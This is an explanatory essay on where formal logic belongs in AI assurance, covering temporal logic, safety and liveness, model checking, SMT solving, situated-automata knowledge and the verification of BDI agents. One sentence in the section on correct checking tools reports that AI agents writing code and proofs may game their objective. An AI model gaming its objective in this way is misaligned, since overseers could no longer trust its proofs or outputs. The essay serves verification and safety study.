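# Where formal logic belongs in AI assurance: in the agent's reasoning or in the designer's analysis

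## Two uses of logic and the parts of a safety guarantee

Formal logic studies languages with exact rules for building sentences, determining when they are true, and deriving one sentence from others. Computer scientists have long used such languages to prove that programs do what their programmers intend, a practice called formal methods. AI researchers also use them to let an artificial agent represent its situation and work out what to do.

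Both uses can serve safety. A warehouse vehicle might store the sentence "if a person is close, stand still" and check it before every move. Or its engineers might prove that the vehicle always stands still when a person is close, even though no such sentence appears in its software. The difference matters more when training has produced part of the software, because the engineers cannot read that part to check for the rule.

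*Formal Methods in DAI*, a chapter by Singh, Rao and Georgeff on logic for distributed artificial intelligence, distinguishes two uses of logic. Logic can be an internal specification language, which the agent itself uses in reasoning or acting, or an external metalanguage, which the designer uses to specify the agent and verify how it will behave. With the external use, the agent may be unable to reason at all. Here, logic in the agent means formulas that the agent itself stores and reasons with when it chooses actions. Logic in the designer's analysis means formulas that people or their tools use to specify, build or verify the agent, even if the agent does not contain those formulas.

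Ideally, one language would serve both the agent's reasoning and the designer's analysis, since the underlying mathematics is often much the same. Singh and his co-authors thought this generally infeasible, because more expressive languages take longer to compute with. An agent in a changing environment needs an answer before the environment changes, so its language has to be fast. The designer can leave a proof running over a weekend but wants to describe everything that several agents might do in every possible future, so the designer's language has to be expressive. Although the chapter spends many pages on belief, intention and branching time, its practical agent stores its current beliefs only as bare facts, possibly negated, with no "or" or "if … then" between them. Singh and his co-authors concluded that the designer's use of logic is the more practical one, at least when the logic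 is expressive. Their conclusion is about computing time and leaves open which use gives the better safety guarantee.

### Formulas, models and traces

A formula is a sentence of a logic, such as *rains → wet-road*, which means "if it rains, then the road is wet". A model, in the logician's sense, is a simplified picture of reality that fixes which basic statements are true. The example formula is false in a model where it rains and the road is dry, but true in one where it rains and the road is wet. When a formula p is true in a model M, logicians say that M satisfies p, written M ⊨ p.

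A model in which it does not rain satisfies *rains → wet-road*, whether or not the road is wet. Likewise, the vehicle's rule "if a person is close, stand still" is true whenever the vehicle's picture of the world contains no person, even if that picture is wrong.

A proof is a finite series of steps, each of which is an axiom, a premise or the result of applying a rule of inference to earlier steps. For example, one such rule lets us derive *wet-road* from *rains* and *rains → wet-road* without looking at the road.

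These formulas describe a single moment, but safety requirements concern sequences of events. Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, supplied a language for describing such sequences. Earlier work on correctness had mostly treated a program as something that takes an input, computes an output and stops. An operating system does not fit that description because it normally keeps running. Pnueli described a system by its possible states, its initial state and a relation between each state and the states that may follow it. One run of the system is then a sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. This sequence, together with the actions taken along the way, is called a trace.

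Temporal logic adds operators that range over a trace. G *p* means that *p* holds now and at every later step. F *p* means that *p* holds now or at some later step. Suppose the vehicle's trace has four steps: it moves through an empty aisle, is still moving when a person comes close, stops, and arrives at the loading dock. The formula F *dock* is true of this trace, but G ¬(*person* ∧ *moving*), which means "never is a person close while the vehicle moves", is false because of the second step. The operators can also be nested, so Pnueli's requirement on an operating system, that every request eventually receives a response, becomes G(*request* → F *response*).

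### Safety and liveness

One of the two formulas about the vehicle is a safety property, which states that something will not happen, and the other is a liveness property, which states that something must happen. Both terms come from Lamport's *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (1977).

In Lamport's first example, one process, the producer, puts messages into a buffer with room for *b* of them, while another, the consumer, takes them out. The safety property is that the buffer always holds between 0 and *b* messages. The two processes can interleave in too many ways to test every case. Lamport instead attaches an assertion to each point in the program, shows that the assertions hold at the start, and then shows that any single step from a state where they hold leads to another such state. The case that needs the most care is when the producer has checked for room but has not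 yet added its message. The consumer may act in that gap, but it can only free up more room, so the check remains valid. By induction, the property holds for as long as the program runs. A statement that stays true in this way is called an invariant.

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made both notions exact. Treat every run as an infinite sequence of states, repeating the last state if the program stops, and let a property P be a set of such sequences. Then:

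- P is a safety property if every sequence that violates P has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair.
- P is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states, however unpromising, has some continuation that satisfies P.

So an observer who watches a run can detect a violation of a safety property at a definite step, but can never detect one of a liveness property. A vehicle that has circled the warehouse for a week has not violated F *dock*, because it could still reach the dock. "Reaches the dock within 500 steps" is a safety property, because an observer can tell by step 500 whether the vehicle has violated it.

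Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. "The vehicle keeps clear of people until it reaches the dock, and it does reach the dock" combines a safety property about people with a liveness property about arriving. A vehicle that nobody switches on satisfies the safety property, because it never moves near a person, but it never reaches the dock. In *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, the report of a workshop of verification and robotics researchers, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) call a system passively safe if it remains safe when it performs no actions. The warehouse vehicle is passively safe, but a drone in mid-air is not, so refusing every doubtful action is a sensible fallback for the vehicle but would make the drone crash.

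### Theorem proving, model checking and SMT solving

Designers have three main kinds of tool for establishing such properties. The first is theorem proving, in which either a person writes a proof in the sense above and a computer checks the steps, or a program searches for the steps. Lamport's argument is an example. Theorem proving can handle infinitely many states, but someone usually has to find the right invariant.

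*Model Checking*, the 2007 Turing Award lecture by Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis, describes model checking as an algorithmic way to determine whether an abstract model of a design satisfies a temporal-logic formula. If the vehicle and one person are in a corridor of ten cells, and the vehicle is either moving or stopped, the model has 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 states. To check a safety property, the checker starts from the initial states and follows every permitted transition until it reaches a forbidden state or finds no new states. If it reaches a forbidden state, it returns the path that led there as a counterexample for the designer to study. Adding a second person raises the count to 2,000 states, and this kind of growth is a persistent problem for model checking.

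An SMT solver (the letters stand for "satisfiability modulo theories") decides whether any values of the variables make a formula with arithmetic true. Designers typically use it backwards, by describing the accident and hoping that no values fit. Say the vehicle covers at most 2 metres per step and may move only when the nearest person is at least 3 metres away. Can it end a step less than 1 metre from someone who is standing still? With *v* for the distance covered and *d* for the initial gap, the query is

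0 ≤ *v* ≤ 2 and *d* ≥ 3 and *d* − *v* < 1.

No numbers fit, so the solver returns "unsat" (unsatisfiable). Program verifiers work the same way on a larger scale. Verus, which checks Rust programs, accepts a function if the solver z3 returns "unsat" for each of its queries, as *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) explains.

### What changes when a component is learned

All this requires something definite to check. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016) point out in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* that this is no problem in most traditional applications, where the system is a C program or a circuit in a hardware description language and the work is to remove irrelevant detail.

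A learned component is a part whose behaviour comes from training rather than written rules. It is usually a neural network, which multiplies its inputs by numbers set during training, adds up the results, passes each sum through a simple function and repeats this over many layers. A learned component may handle perception, turning camera images into statements such as "person close", or it may be the policy, which maps what the agent observes to what it does.

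Anyone can print out the numbers in a deep network, but the printout doesn't explain the network's behavior. In *Trustworthy AI*, Wing (2020) compares a deep network, in rough terms, to a complex structure of if-then-else statements that a human would be unlikely ever to write. The comparison fits the common kind of unit that outputs its sum when the sum is positive and zero otherwise. Three hundred such units allow up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of branches, and none of the branches is labeled "person". An engineer can find the line that stops the vehicle in a hand-written controller, but the network has no such line.

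Even when people cannot read a trained network, they can still prove things about it, because it is an exactly defined function. Farrell and colleagues list SMT solving among several techniques that researchers apply to such networks. For whole physical systems with learned parts, *ScenicProver* (2025) calls full verification a long-standing goal that "has proven intractable". It presents a framework that instead combines formal proofs about some components with probabilistic guarantees from simulated tests of others.

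Writing the specification is also harder. Seshia and his co-authors have no ready formula for specifying a module that tells humans from other objects, and they advise specifying the whole vehicle instead. The requirement "Keep a minimum distance from every object while moving" is easy to write down and doesn't refer to a network.

### The general form of a guarantee

Wing writes the traditional verification task as E, M ⊨ P: in environment E, the system M satisfies the property P. For an agent it helps to spell out what varies. Let π be the policy, φ the specification, and E the set of environment behaviours that the environment model allows. The guarantee then reads:

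for every behaviour *e* in E, the trace that π and *e* produce together satisfies φ.

This promise covers only one policy. If engineers retrain the network, they have a new policy and need a new proof. A stronger promise would begin "for every policy π and every behaviour *e* in E". If the policy controls the motors directly, this promise is impossible to keep for any useful specification, since some policies steer straight at people. It becomes achievable when another component between the policy and the motors can replace the policy's choice. The promise then concerns the traces of the combined system, and it still holds after engineers retrain the network.

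Some guarantees limit the probability of a violation instead of ruling it out for every behaviour. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which proposes building AI systems around a world model, a safety specification and a verifier, also accepts a sound upper bound on that probability. The bound holds relative to the world model, so somebody has to specify how likely the various behaviours are. Wing raises a corresponding difficulty for learned models. A property needs to hold only for the data distributions that the real world produces, but describing those in advance takes assumptions that themselves need checking.

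*What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) explains how a proof about a model becomes a fact about a machine. It states that if the model has a property, and the assumptions that tie the model to the deployed system are true, then the deployed system has that property. If an assumption is false, the theorem is still correct, but it no longer guarantees anything about the deployed system. Four things in particular have to be right.

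The specification must express what people want. Farrell and colleagues give two examples of requirements that are hard to define: avoiding collisions with pedestrians, which at least looks measurable, and being "polite" by letting people pass when culturally appropriate.

The environment model must include everything that can happen. In the SMT example the person stood still. If the person can also walk up to 1 metre towards the vehicle in the same step, the query has a solution, because the vehicle covers 2 metres of the 3-metre gap and the person covers the remaining 1. Each answer is correct for its own environment model E. Designers therefore prefer a model that allows more behaviours than can occur. But for a car in rush-hour traffic, Seshia and his co-authors expect a very permissive model to produce so many spurious bug reports that verification becomes useless in practice, and they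 doubt that anyone can list all the relevant variables.

Grounding, the link between a symbol and what it stands for, must hold. In the formula, *person* is true when the model marks it true, but in the vehicle a camera and a learned detector determine its value. Li and colleagues found this link poorly documented. They extracted 423 assumptions from 104 papers on control, verification and run-time assurance and gave them descriptive tags. Modelling assumptions made up 53.8 per cent of the tags, sensing and perception together made up 8.5 per cent, and explicit assumptions about neural networks were rare. The counts cover only what papers state, and some perception assumptions are implicit in larger abstract models. Still, readers will often find no figure for how good the detector must be for a safety claim to hold.

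The checking tool must be correct. A solver can return "unsat" for a formula that has a solution, and a verifier built on it will then accept a faulty program. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* assumes that any solver may do this, and that AI agents writing code and proofs may be wrong or may game their objective. It therefore requires certificates that small, separately proved checkers can examine. Further proof can thus reduce how much of a tool must be trusted, though some trusted base always remains. Proof helps less with the specification. The same paper protects a specification from tampering once people have reviewed it, but states that the reviewed specification may still be wrong, which no proof can exclude. *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (2026), which discusses checking proofs while a system runs, likewise states that a checked step neither supplies a legitimate specification nor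 establishes its premises about the environment.

### When, by what, and with what force

The division into internal and external logic is a good start, but it classifies real designs poorly. Singh, Rao and Georgeff describe a design that fits both categories. A designer writes coordination requirements for several agents as temporal-logic formulas, which makes the formulas external. A compiler then distributes most of the resulting decision-making information among the agents, where it constrains what they do at run time. The formulas are therefore also used inside the running system, although the agents need not understand them.

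Suppose an engineer gives a learned policy the text of a formal safety rule as one of its inputs. The rule is then in the agent, in a sense, but it may have no effect because the network may not use that input.

A better way to sort such cases is to ask when the formula is evaluated, which component evaluates it, and whether the learned component can ignore the result. The table applies these questions to a BDI agent, a shield and an offline proof about a trained network. A BDI agent is a program with explicit beliefs, desires and intentions, and with rules that select plans. A shield is a run-time component, computed from an environment model, that allows only actions after which the system can still be kept safe.

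| Design | When does something evaluate the formula? | Which component evaluates it? | Can the learned component ignore the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDI agent | At each decision, while the agent runs | The agent's own interpreter, which compares the conditions of plans with stored beliefs | No, if it only supplies beliefs. Yes, if it chooses the actions and merely receives the plans as advice |
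| Shield | Tools work out the safe actions beforehand; the shield applies the result at each step | A separate component between the policy and the motors | No, provided that every action passes through the shield |
| Offline proof | Before deployment | The designer's verification tool | There is no run-time result to ignore. The proof covers this one network, and retraining ends its validity |

A "no" in the last column applies only to the verdict, not to the facts behind it. If the shield uses a trained detector to check whether a person is close, and the detector misses the person, the shield will apply its rule correctly but treat the aisle as empty and let the vehicle drive on.

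## Must a machine contain the sentences it knows?

The warehouse vehicle has a switch behind its bumper that closes when the bumper touches something. The switch stores no sentences, but it seems natural to say that once it closes, the vehicle knows it has hit something. This is at best imprecise on the prevailing view in AI, as Rosenschein described it in *Formal Theories Of Knowledge In AI and Robotics* (1985). On that view, a machine knows a fact only if its state encodes a sentence that states the fact, or other sentences from which that sentence can be derived by rules of logic. If that is right, a learned component without formulas knows nothing, and designers who want to reason about an agent's knowledge must first put logic in the agent.

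### Knowledge as stored sentences

McCarthy's *Programs with Common Sense* (1959) proposed an early machine of this kind, the advice taker. It would keep a list of premises in a formal language and draw immediate conclusions from them. If a conclusion was an imperative, the program would carry it out. A vehicle built this way might hold the sentences "a person is close" and "if a person is close, stand still", deduce "stand still", and stop.

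McCarthy expected that people could improve the program's behaviour "merely by making statements to it". Someone could add "forklifts need 3 metres of room" without knowing how the program works or much about what it already holds. McCarthy contrasted this with nerve nets, the neural networks of the time, in which a small change in behaviour that is easy to describe in words has no simple counterpart in the network. This is still a fair complaint about learned components, since an engineer who wants a trained network to follow the forklift rule usually has to train it further.

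Stored sentences also make conclusions easy to explain. The derivation of "stand still" is a short proof, so an engineer can print the premises behind any stop. But the printout doesn't show whether the premises were true. If the vehicle still stores "a person is close" an hour after the person has left, it will derive "stand still" by a valid proof and stay stopped in an empty aisle.

A program that contains the sentences it knows has to keep them up to date and finish its deductions before the world changes. Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1990), in *The Synthesis of Intelligent Real-Time Systems*, judged this often impractical for machines that interact with their surroundings continuously and at high speed. They wanted to keep the readable statements but eliminate deduction at run time.

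### Knowledge as correlation with the world

Rosenschein's alternative, the situated-automata approach, defines knowledge by how the machine's state relates to its surroundings:

a machine in state *s* knows *p* if *p* is true in every possible world-state in which the machine is in state *s*.

A world-state here covers the machine and whatever matters around it. Suppose the vehicle's bumper switch can close only when something touches the bumper. Then something is touching the bumper in every possible world-state where the switch is closed, so a vehicle with a closed switch knows that something is touching it. The formula "something is touching the bumper" appears only in the designer's analysis.

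Rosenschein and Kaelbling pointed out in *The synthesis of digital machines with provable epistemic properties* (1986) that knowledge in this sense obeys S5, a standard logic of knowledge, even though the machine stores no formulas. S5 is a modal logic that adds to ordinary logic an operator K, "the machine knows that". Its axioms hold because K *p* means that *p* is true in every possible world-state in which the machine is in its present state.

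- K *p* → *p*. The actual world-state belongs to *S*, so whatever is true throughout *S* is actually true.
- K *p* ∧ K(*p* → *q*) → K *q*. If *p* and *p* → *q* are both true throughout *S*, so is *q*.
- K *p* → K K *p*. The machine is in the same state throughout *S*, so every member of *S* gives the same set *S*, and K *p* is true in all of them.
- ¬K *p* → K ¬K *p*. For the same reason, if K *p* is false in one member of *S*, it is false in all of them.

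These axioms imply that the machine knows every logical consequence of what it knows. A register that holds the number 8,051 "knows" that its contents equal 83 × 97, because 8,051 = 83 × 97 in every world-state, even if the machine has no circuit for multiplying. Philosophers call this problem logical omniscience. Rapaport's *Reasoning About Knowledge*, which reviews papers from a 1986 conference, describes several attempts to avoid it, including Levesque's distinction between the facts an agent is explicitly aware of and their logical consequences.

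Fagin, Halpern and Vardi (1986), in *What Can Machines Know?*, keep the axioms because, they argue, this kind of knowledge is for the system designer to reason with, and the machine itself cannot answer questions from it. But knowledge in this sense implies nothing about what the machine will do. If the wire from the bumper switch to the brakes has come loose, the closed switch still carries the information that the vehicle has hit something, but the vehicle keeps driving, so a safety argument has to cover the wire as well.

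### Compiling statements into a circuit

Rosenschein and Kaelbling also used the definition to build machines. Their compiler RULER takes statements about the world and produces a circuit whose states carry the information that the designer asked for. Kaelbling (1991), in *A Situated-Automata Approach to the Design of Embedded Agents*, illustrated it with rain. The designer supplies four statements:

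- Whenever input bit 1 is on, it is raining.
- Whenever it is raining, the ground is wet.
- If the ground is wet, it stays wet until the sun comes out.
- If the output bit is on, the ground is wet. (This is what the designer wants the circuit to guarantee.)

The circuit also needs some sign of the sun, so suppose that input bit 2 is on only while the sun is hidden. RULER works backwards from the wanted output, much as the logic-programming language Prolog does. What would guarantee that the ground is wet now? Either bit 1 is on, or the circuit has a memory bit left on from the step before. And what would guarantee that the ground will be wet at the next step? It is wet now and the sun is hidden. This gives:

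*output* now = *bit 1* or *memory*

*memory* at the next step = *output* now and *bit 2*

The circuit can be built from an OR gate, an AND gate and a one-step delay. Its memory bit starts in the off state because the designer said nothing about the ground's initial condition. None of the designer's statements remain in the circuit, which updates in constant time.

Rosenschein proved that the states of such a machine mean what the designer intended, provided that the inputs do. The proof is by induction, like Lamport's argument about the message buffer. The memory bit is not wrong at the start, and if it is not wrong at one step and the inputs are accurate, it is not wrong at the next. If someone spills coffee on the rain sensor, bit 1 is no longer accurate, and the output bit will come on when the ground is dry.

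The guarantee also applies only when the output bit is on. When the bit is off, the ground may be dry, or it may be wet without the circuit having detected it. A vehicle that slows down only when the bit is on may therefore drive at full speed on wet ground. Its designer should have specified a bit that is on only when the ground is dry.

The circuit may need exponentially many gates in the worst case, and if the language for describing the world is unrestricted, the compiler's task becomes undecidable. RULER therefore accepts only simple rules of the form "if all of these hold, then that holds". In the 1990 report, Rosenschein and Kaelbling say it handled several small examples of tracking and grouping objects. A designer can also stop the compiler early, and the circuit will still be correct, though it may carry less information.

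Compilation gives up part of what McCarthy wanted. The designer can still add a sentence, such as "there is a roof over the loading dock", but must recompile the circuit before it takes effect. In *Representation and Learning in Situated Agents* (1993), Kaelbling argues that symbols inside the machine are often inefficient and hard to keep correct, but she also identifies cases where they are preferable.

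*Goals as Parallel Program Specifications* (Kaelbling, 1988) describes GAPPS, a companion compiler that handles actions. The programmer writes a top-level goal and rules that reduce goals to more specific ones, for example "to get to a place, turn to face it if you are not facing it, and otherwise move towards it". GAPPS turns these into condition-action pairs. At each step, the resulting circuit outputs the action for the first true condition, or an error signal if none is true.

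GAPPS guarantees more about safety than about liveness. If the goal is to maintain a condition that is already true, a correct action must keep it true at the next step. If the goal is to achieve something, a correct action only has to be consistent with achieving it eventually, so a robot that wanders forever can meet that standard. Kaelbling conceded that this seems too weak, but saw no good way to define progress for every domain at once.

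### How the rest of the system affects knowledge

The S5 axioms hold in every system that fits the definition. Further laws of knowledge hold in some systems, and Fagin and colleagues showed that these depend on details such as memory and message delivery.

In their example, two robots, Alice and Bob, are interested in whether it is raining in San Francisco. Alice does not know, but she does know that either it is raining and Bob knows it, or it is not raining and Bob does not know that it isn't. S5 permits this state of knowledge. But Alice cannot be in this state if the robots first observe the weather independently and then exchange honest messages, if they never forget anything, and if the weather does not affect the messages.

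To see why, suppose it is not raining. Then neither robot knows that it isn't. Bob could truthfully send "I don't know that it is raining", and Alice would conclude that it is not. But two robots that start with no knowledge of the weather cannot discover it just by talking to each other, so it must be raining. The same reasoning works in every world-state compatible with Alice's information, so Alice knows that it is raining, which contradicts the assumption that she doesn't.

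The result is different if we replace the rain with the statement "the line between Alice and Bob is working". Alice sends "hello", and Bob receives it, so Bob knows that the line is working. Alice cannot tell whether her message arrived, but she knows that if the line is working, Bob knows it, and that if it is dead, Bob cannot tell whether the line is dead or Alice has sent nothing. This state of knowledge was impossible with the rain, but it is possible here because the condition of the line affects which messages arrive.

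Fagin and colleagues proved that under the assumptions of the rain case, S5 needs an extra axiom to be complete. Under this axiom, if the robots' pooled information rules out some state of the environment, then at least one robot can rule it out alone. If any one of the assumptions about independent observation, memory or the environment's influence is dropped, the axiom is no longer valid in general, and S5 alone is complete again. Real machines often break these assumptions. A machine that never forgets generally needs unlimited memory, and even the rain circuit cannot tell whether the rain stopped one step ago or a hundred. Two warehouse vehicles that report to each other by radio break another assumption if the metal shelving that blocks an aisle also blocks the signal.

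### What a trained classifier knows

The definition works the same way whether a compiler or a training run produced the machine. Take a trained network that looks at the warehouse floor through a camera and has one output, which is on for "wet" and off otherwise. Suppose that only four kinds of world-state are possible, and that they occur with these invented frequencies:

| World-state | Floor | "Wet" output | Images per 1,000 |
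|---|---|---|---|
| Puddle in bright light | Wet | On | 150 |
| Puddle in dim light | Wet | On | 49 |
| Matt floor | Dry | Off | 800 |
| Polished floor reflecting a lamp | Dry | On | 1 |

The network is right about 999 images in 1,000. But when its output is on, it does not know that the floor is wet, even if the camera is pointed at a real puddle, because the output is also on in one possible state where the floor is dry. The last column does not affect this conclusion, which would be the same if the polished floor were a thousand times rarer.

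When the output is off, the network does know that the floor is dry, because the output is off only when the floor is matt. This is the knowledge that matters for a vehicle that drives fast only when the output is off, and the mistake about the polished floor only delays it. But a thin film of water that the camera cannot see would add a fifth row, with a wet floor and the output off, and the network would then no longer know that the floor is dry either.

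Designers who find this standard too strict can restrict the possible states. If the warehouse manager bans floor polish, the last row disappears, and the same output of the same network now carries the information that the floor is wet. Kaelbling and Rosenschein (1990), in *Action and Planning in Embedded Agents*, state the general principle that the more constrained the rest of the system is, the more a designer can deduce from a given internal state. But the knowledge lasts only while the ban holds, and if a contractor polishes the floor anyway, the output will look the same. A designer can also easily cheat by declaring impossible every state in which the network makes a mistake, so a restriction needs some independent support, such as regular inspections of the floor.

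The other option is to use probabilities. In the table, 199 of the 200 images for which the output is on show a wet floor, so the probability of a wet floor given that output is 99.5 per cent. This figure is useful, but it depends on how common each state is, and it would be lower in a warehouse with more polished floors. High probability also lacks some of the properties of knowledge. A highly probable claim may be false, which K *p* → *p* rules out for a known one. If a machine makes 100 claims that are each 99.5 per cent probable, with independent errors, the probability that all of them are true is about 61 per cent.

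Probabilities also make it harder to build a system from separate parts. If one component knows *p* in the strict sense, then that component combined with any other also knows *p*, because a second component can only narrow down the possible world-states. Designers can therefore work on the parts separately. Rosenschein and Kaelbling found that this does not hold for probabilities. Suppose the vehicle also has a glare sensor that comes on only for the polished floor. When the network's output is on, the floor is very probably wet, but when the glare sensor is on as well, the floor is certainly dry. To address this, they had the designer assert bounds on the probabilities given partial information about the machine's state. But if the bound has to hold whatever the glare sensor shows, the best lower bound on the probability that the floor is wet is zero.

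### From four rows to a large network

A machine does not have to contain the sentences it knows, and a designer can apply logic to a machine that contains none. But the designer may not be able to carry out the analysis. The table has four rows, whereas a black-and-white camera with only 100 × 100 pixels can produce 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ different images, and the designer also has to specify which states of the floor could produce each one.

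Even when designers choose the program themselves, finding one that fits a specification about knowledge can take a lot of computation. To make the search easier, Huang and van der Meyden (2016), in *The complexity of approximations for epistemic synthesis*, reduce it to a series of model-checking problems that use approximations. With a trained network, the designer has even less freedom. RULER constructs gates to match the intended meanings, but a trained network already exists, so the designer has to work out which world-states go with each output.

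Rosenschein and Kaelbling's project got stuck on perception. They used their theory to analyse existing vision algorithms that match image features to models of known objects, and came to understand the logic of those algorithms better. But they did not learn how to extend the algorithms to less constrained surroundings, or how to compile a description of such surroundings into a circuit that recognises what is there.

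## How BDI agents decide by rules that can be checked

BDI agents look up stored sentences whenever they choose what to do, whereas RULER's circuits contain none of the designer's sentences. An agent's beliefs are its stored information about itself and its surroundings, and they may be incomplete or wrong. Its desires are the goals it is meant to achieve. Its intentions are the goals it is currently acting on, each with a plan it has selected. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025) traces the model to the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of people as planning agents.

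The Procedural Reasoning System (PRS), which Georgeff and Lansky introduced in 1987, was an influential early system of this kind. PRS stores plans that programmers wrote in advance and selects among them at run time. Planning from scratch usually takes too much computation for a machine with tight deadlines, as Vieira, Moreira and colleagues (2007) explain in *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication*. In 1996 Rao condensed the main features of PRS into a small logic-based language, AgentSpeak(L), now usually called AgentSpeak.

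### From an event to an action

An AgentSpeak plan has a triggering event, a context that must match the agent's beliefs, and a body of steps to carry out. The warehouse vehicle might have two plans for delivering a pallet P:

```
+!deliver(P) : clear(main_aisle) <- lift(P); drive(main_aisle); lower(P).
+!deliver(P) : clear(side_aisle) <- lift(P); drive(side_aisle); lower(P).
```

The sign `+!` marks a new goal, the context follows the colon, and the body follows the arrow. The top line means that when the agent gets the goal of delivering P, if it believes the main aisle is clear, it lifts P, drives through the main aisle and puts P down.

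Suppose an order for pallet 7 arrives while the vehicle believes that the side aisle is clear and has no such belief about the main aisle. The program that runs the plans, called the interpreter, then goes through these steps:

1. **Event.** The order adds the goal `deliver(pallet_7)`.
2. **Applicable plans.** Both triggers match the goal, with P standing for pallet 7. The interpreter looks for each context among the beliefs and finds only `clear(side_aisle)`, so only the side-aisle plan is applicable.
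3. **Chosen plan.** The interpreter takes the side-aisle plan. If both aisles had been clear, it would have needed a rule for choosing, such as taking whichever plan comes first in the program.
4. **Intention.** The body of the side-aisle plan becomes an intention with three steps.
5. **Action.** The interpreter carries out `lift(pallet_7)`, puts the rest of the intention at the back of a queue, and reads the sensors again before the next step.

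Gwendolen, a BDI language designed for verification, uses the choosing rule and the queue by default (Kamali, Dennis and colleagues, 2017, *Formal verification of autonomous vehicle platooning*).

Now suppose someone walks into the side aisle just after the lift. The belief `clear(side_aisle)` disappears, but the interpreter has already checked the context and does not check it again before driving. To deal with this, the programmer adds another plan:

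```
+person_close : true <- stop.
```

The new belief `person_close` triggers this plan, and `stop` becomes an intention too. But if new intentions join the back of the queue, the interpreter carries out `drive(side_aisle)` first and `stop` one cycle later. A person reading the three plans could easily miss this fault, because each looks sensible on its own. A computer can find it by trying every order of events, since the interpreter follows fixed rules.

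### Logics, executable specifications and programs

The terms belief, desire and intention appear in logics as well as in programs. BDI logics, which Rao and Georgeff developed in the 1990s, add modal operators for the three attitudes to temporal logic, so that a designer can write "the agent intends to reach the dock and believes that it eventually will". The belief operator B usually follows the same axioms as the knowledge operator K of S5, except that the weaker B *p* → ¬B ¬*p* replaces K *p* → *p*. An agent can therefore have false beliefs, but it cannot believe both *p* and ¬*p*.

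Rao admitted in his AgentSpeak(L) paper that a large gap remained between this theory and practice. He attributed the gap mainly to the complexity of proving theorems or checking models in such expressive logics. Implemented systems had therefore tended to represent beliefs, desires and intentions as data structures rather than modal operators. This fits the view of Singh, Rao and Georgeff that expressive logic is more practical for the designer than for the agent. In AgentSpeak(L), Rao started from the implementation instead and formally described what an interpreter like that of PRS does.

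Concurrent MetateM, a language Michael Fisher developed in the 1990s, closes the gap differently, by running a temporal-logic specification directly. Its rules have the form "if this was true in the past, make that true now or later". Suppose a controller for a narrow aisle has the rules "any vehicle that has just requested a turn eventually gets one" and "no two vehicles get a turn at the same step". If vehicles A and B both request a turn at step 1, the interpreter can give A a turn at step 2 and B a turn at step 3. Executing the specification means building a sequence of states like this one, in which both rules are true. Logicians call such a sequence a model of the specification.

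With direct execution, nobody has to prove that a separate program meets the specification. But the interpreter may make a choice that later leads to a contradiction and have to go back and choose differently, which it cannot do once it has sent a message or moved a vehicle.

In practical BDI languages, such as AgentSpeak and Gwendolen, "the agent believes *p*" means only that *p* is in the agent's list of beliefs or that the interpreter can derive *p* from the list with simple rules like those of Prolog. Such an agent is not logically omniscient, because it believes only what this lookup returns. Vieira and colleagues stress that this definition also gives a definite answer to whether an AgentSpeak agent believes something. For arbitrary software there is no general way to tell, so nobody can check a requirement on its beliefs.

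*Model checking agent programming languages* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes between not believing that a person is close and believing that no person is close. This distinction in the lookup matters for safety. If the camera's cable comes loose and all beliefs that came from the camera lapse, a plan that requires only the absence of the belief `person_close` can then run. A plan that requires the belief `clear(side_aisle)` is safer because it cannot run once that belief has lapsed.

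### Checking the program that will run

Program model checking examines a program itself, rather than a model that somebody has made of the system. Java PathFinder does this for Java programs with a special virtual machine that can return to earlier points in a run and try the alternatives. Dennis and colleagues extended it to agents in Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF). The agent's program runs in an interpreter written in Java, which runs in the special virtual machine. The interpreter notifies the checker whenever the agent reaches a state that matters for the property being checked.

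The properties combine temporal operators with operators for beliefs, goals, intentions and actions. AJPF evaluates B *p* by running the agent's own lookup for *p*. Intending to achieve *p* means having *p* as a goal and having selected a plan for it. The designer's analysis therefore uses modal operators again, but now they describe data structures. "Whenever the agent believes X, it eventually does Y" becomes G(B X → F Y), and the checker can search for a run that violates this property. Dennis and colleagues want to verify why an agent acts as well as what it does, which requires properties that mention more than actions.

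The checker also needs a stand-in for the world. In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013), Dennis, Fisher and colleagues supply sensor reports at random, and the checker explores every possible outcome of each random choice. Because they do not try to predict what the surroundings will do, they replace the usual safety property G ¬*bad*, "nothing bad ever happens", with G B ¬*bad*. They describe this as the agent never believing that something bad happens, but the formula is stricter because it requires the agent always to believe that nothing bad happens. A vehicle with no beliefs about people fits the description, since it never believes that it is about to hit someone, but it violates the formula, since it doesn't believe that it is safe either.

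The team tried the method on the controller of a small satellite, which had not been written with verification in mind. The model checker AJPF explored 33 states in 10 seconds when no thruster could fail, and 16,609 states in about 79 minutes when any of three thrusters could fail. The analysis led the team to add plans for rapidly changing information, such as a thruster reporting another fault just after the agent has repaired it. Simulation and physical tests had not revealed that these plans were missing.

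### The vehicle platoon

Kamali and colleagues verified vehicle platooning, in which a professional driver drives the lead vehicle and the others follow it automatically. To join in the middle, a vehicle sends a request to the leader. The leader signals the vehicle behind the chosen place to drop back, then sends its agreement once there is enough room. The joining vehicle's driver changes lane by hand. The vehicle's software then switches on automatic speed control, closes the gap to the vehicle in front, and switches on automatic steering.

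In each vehicle, a Gwendolen agent makes these decisions. Conventional controllers handle speed and steering, and an abstraction layer turns their continuous data into beliefs such as "close enough to the vehicle in front". The code that AJPF checked is the same code that the team used in a driving simulator and in tests on outdoor rovers. The verified properties include these:

- If the agent never believes that the leader has agreed, it never starts to change lane.
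- If it never believes that it has changed lane, it never switches on automatic speed control.
- If it never believes that it is close enough to the vehicle in front, it never switches on automatic steering.
- If its requests to join always lead it to believe eventually that the leader has agreed, and it is not yet in the right lane, it eventually starts to change lane.

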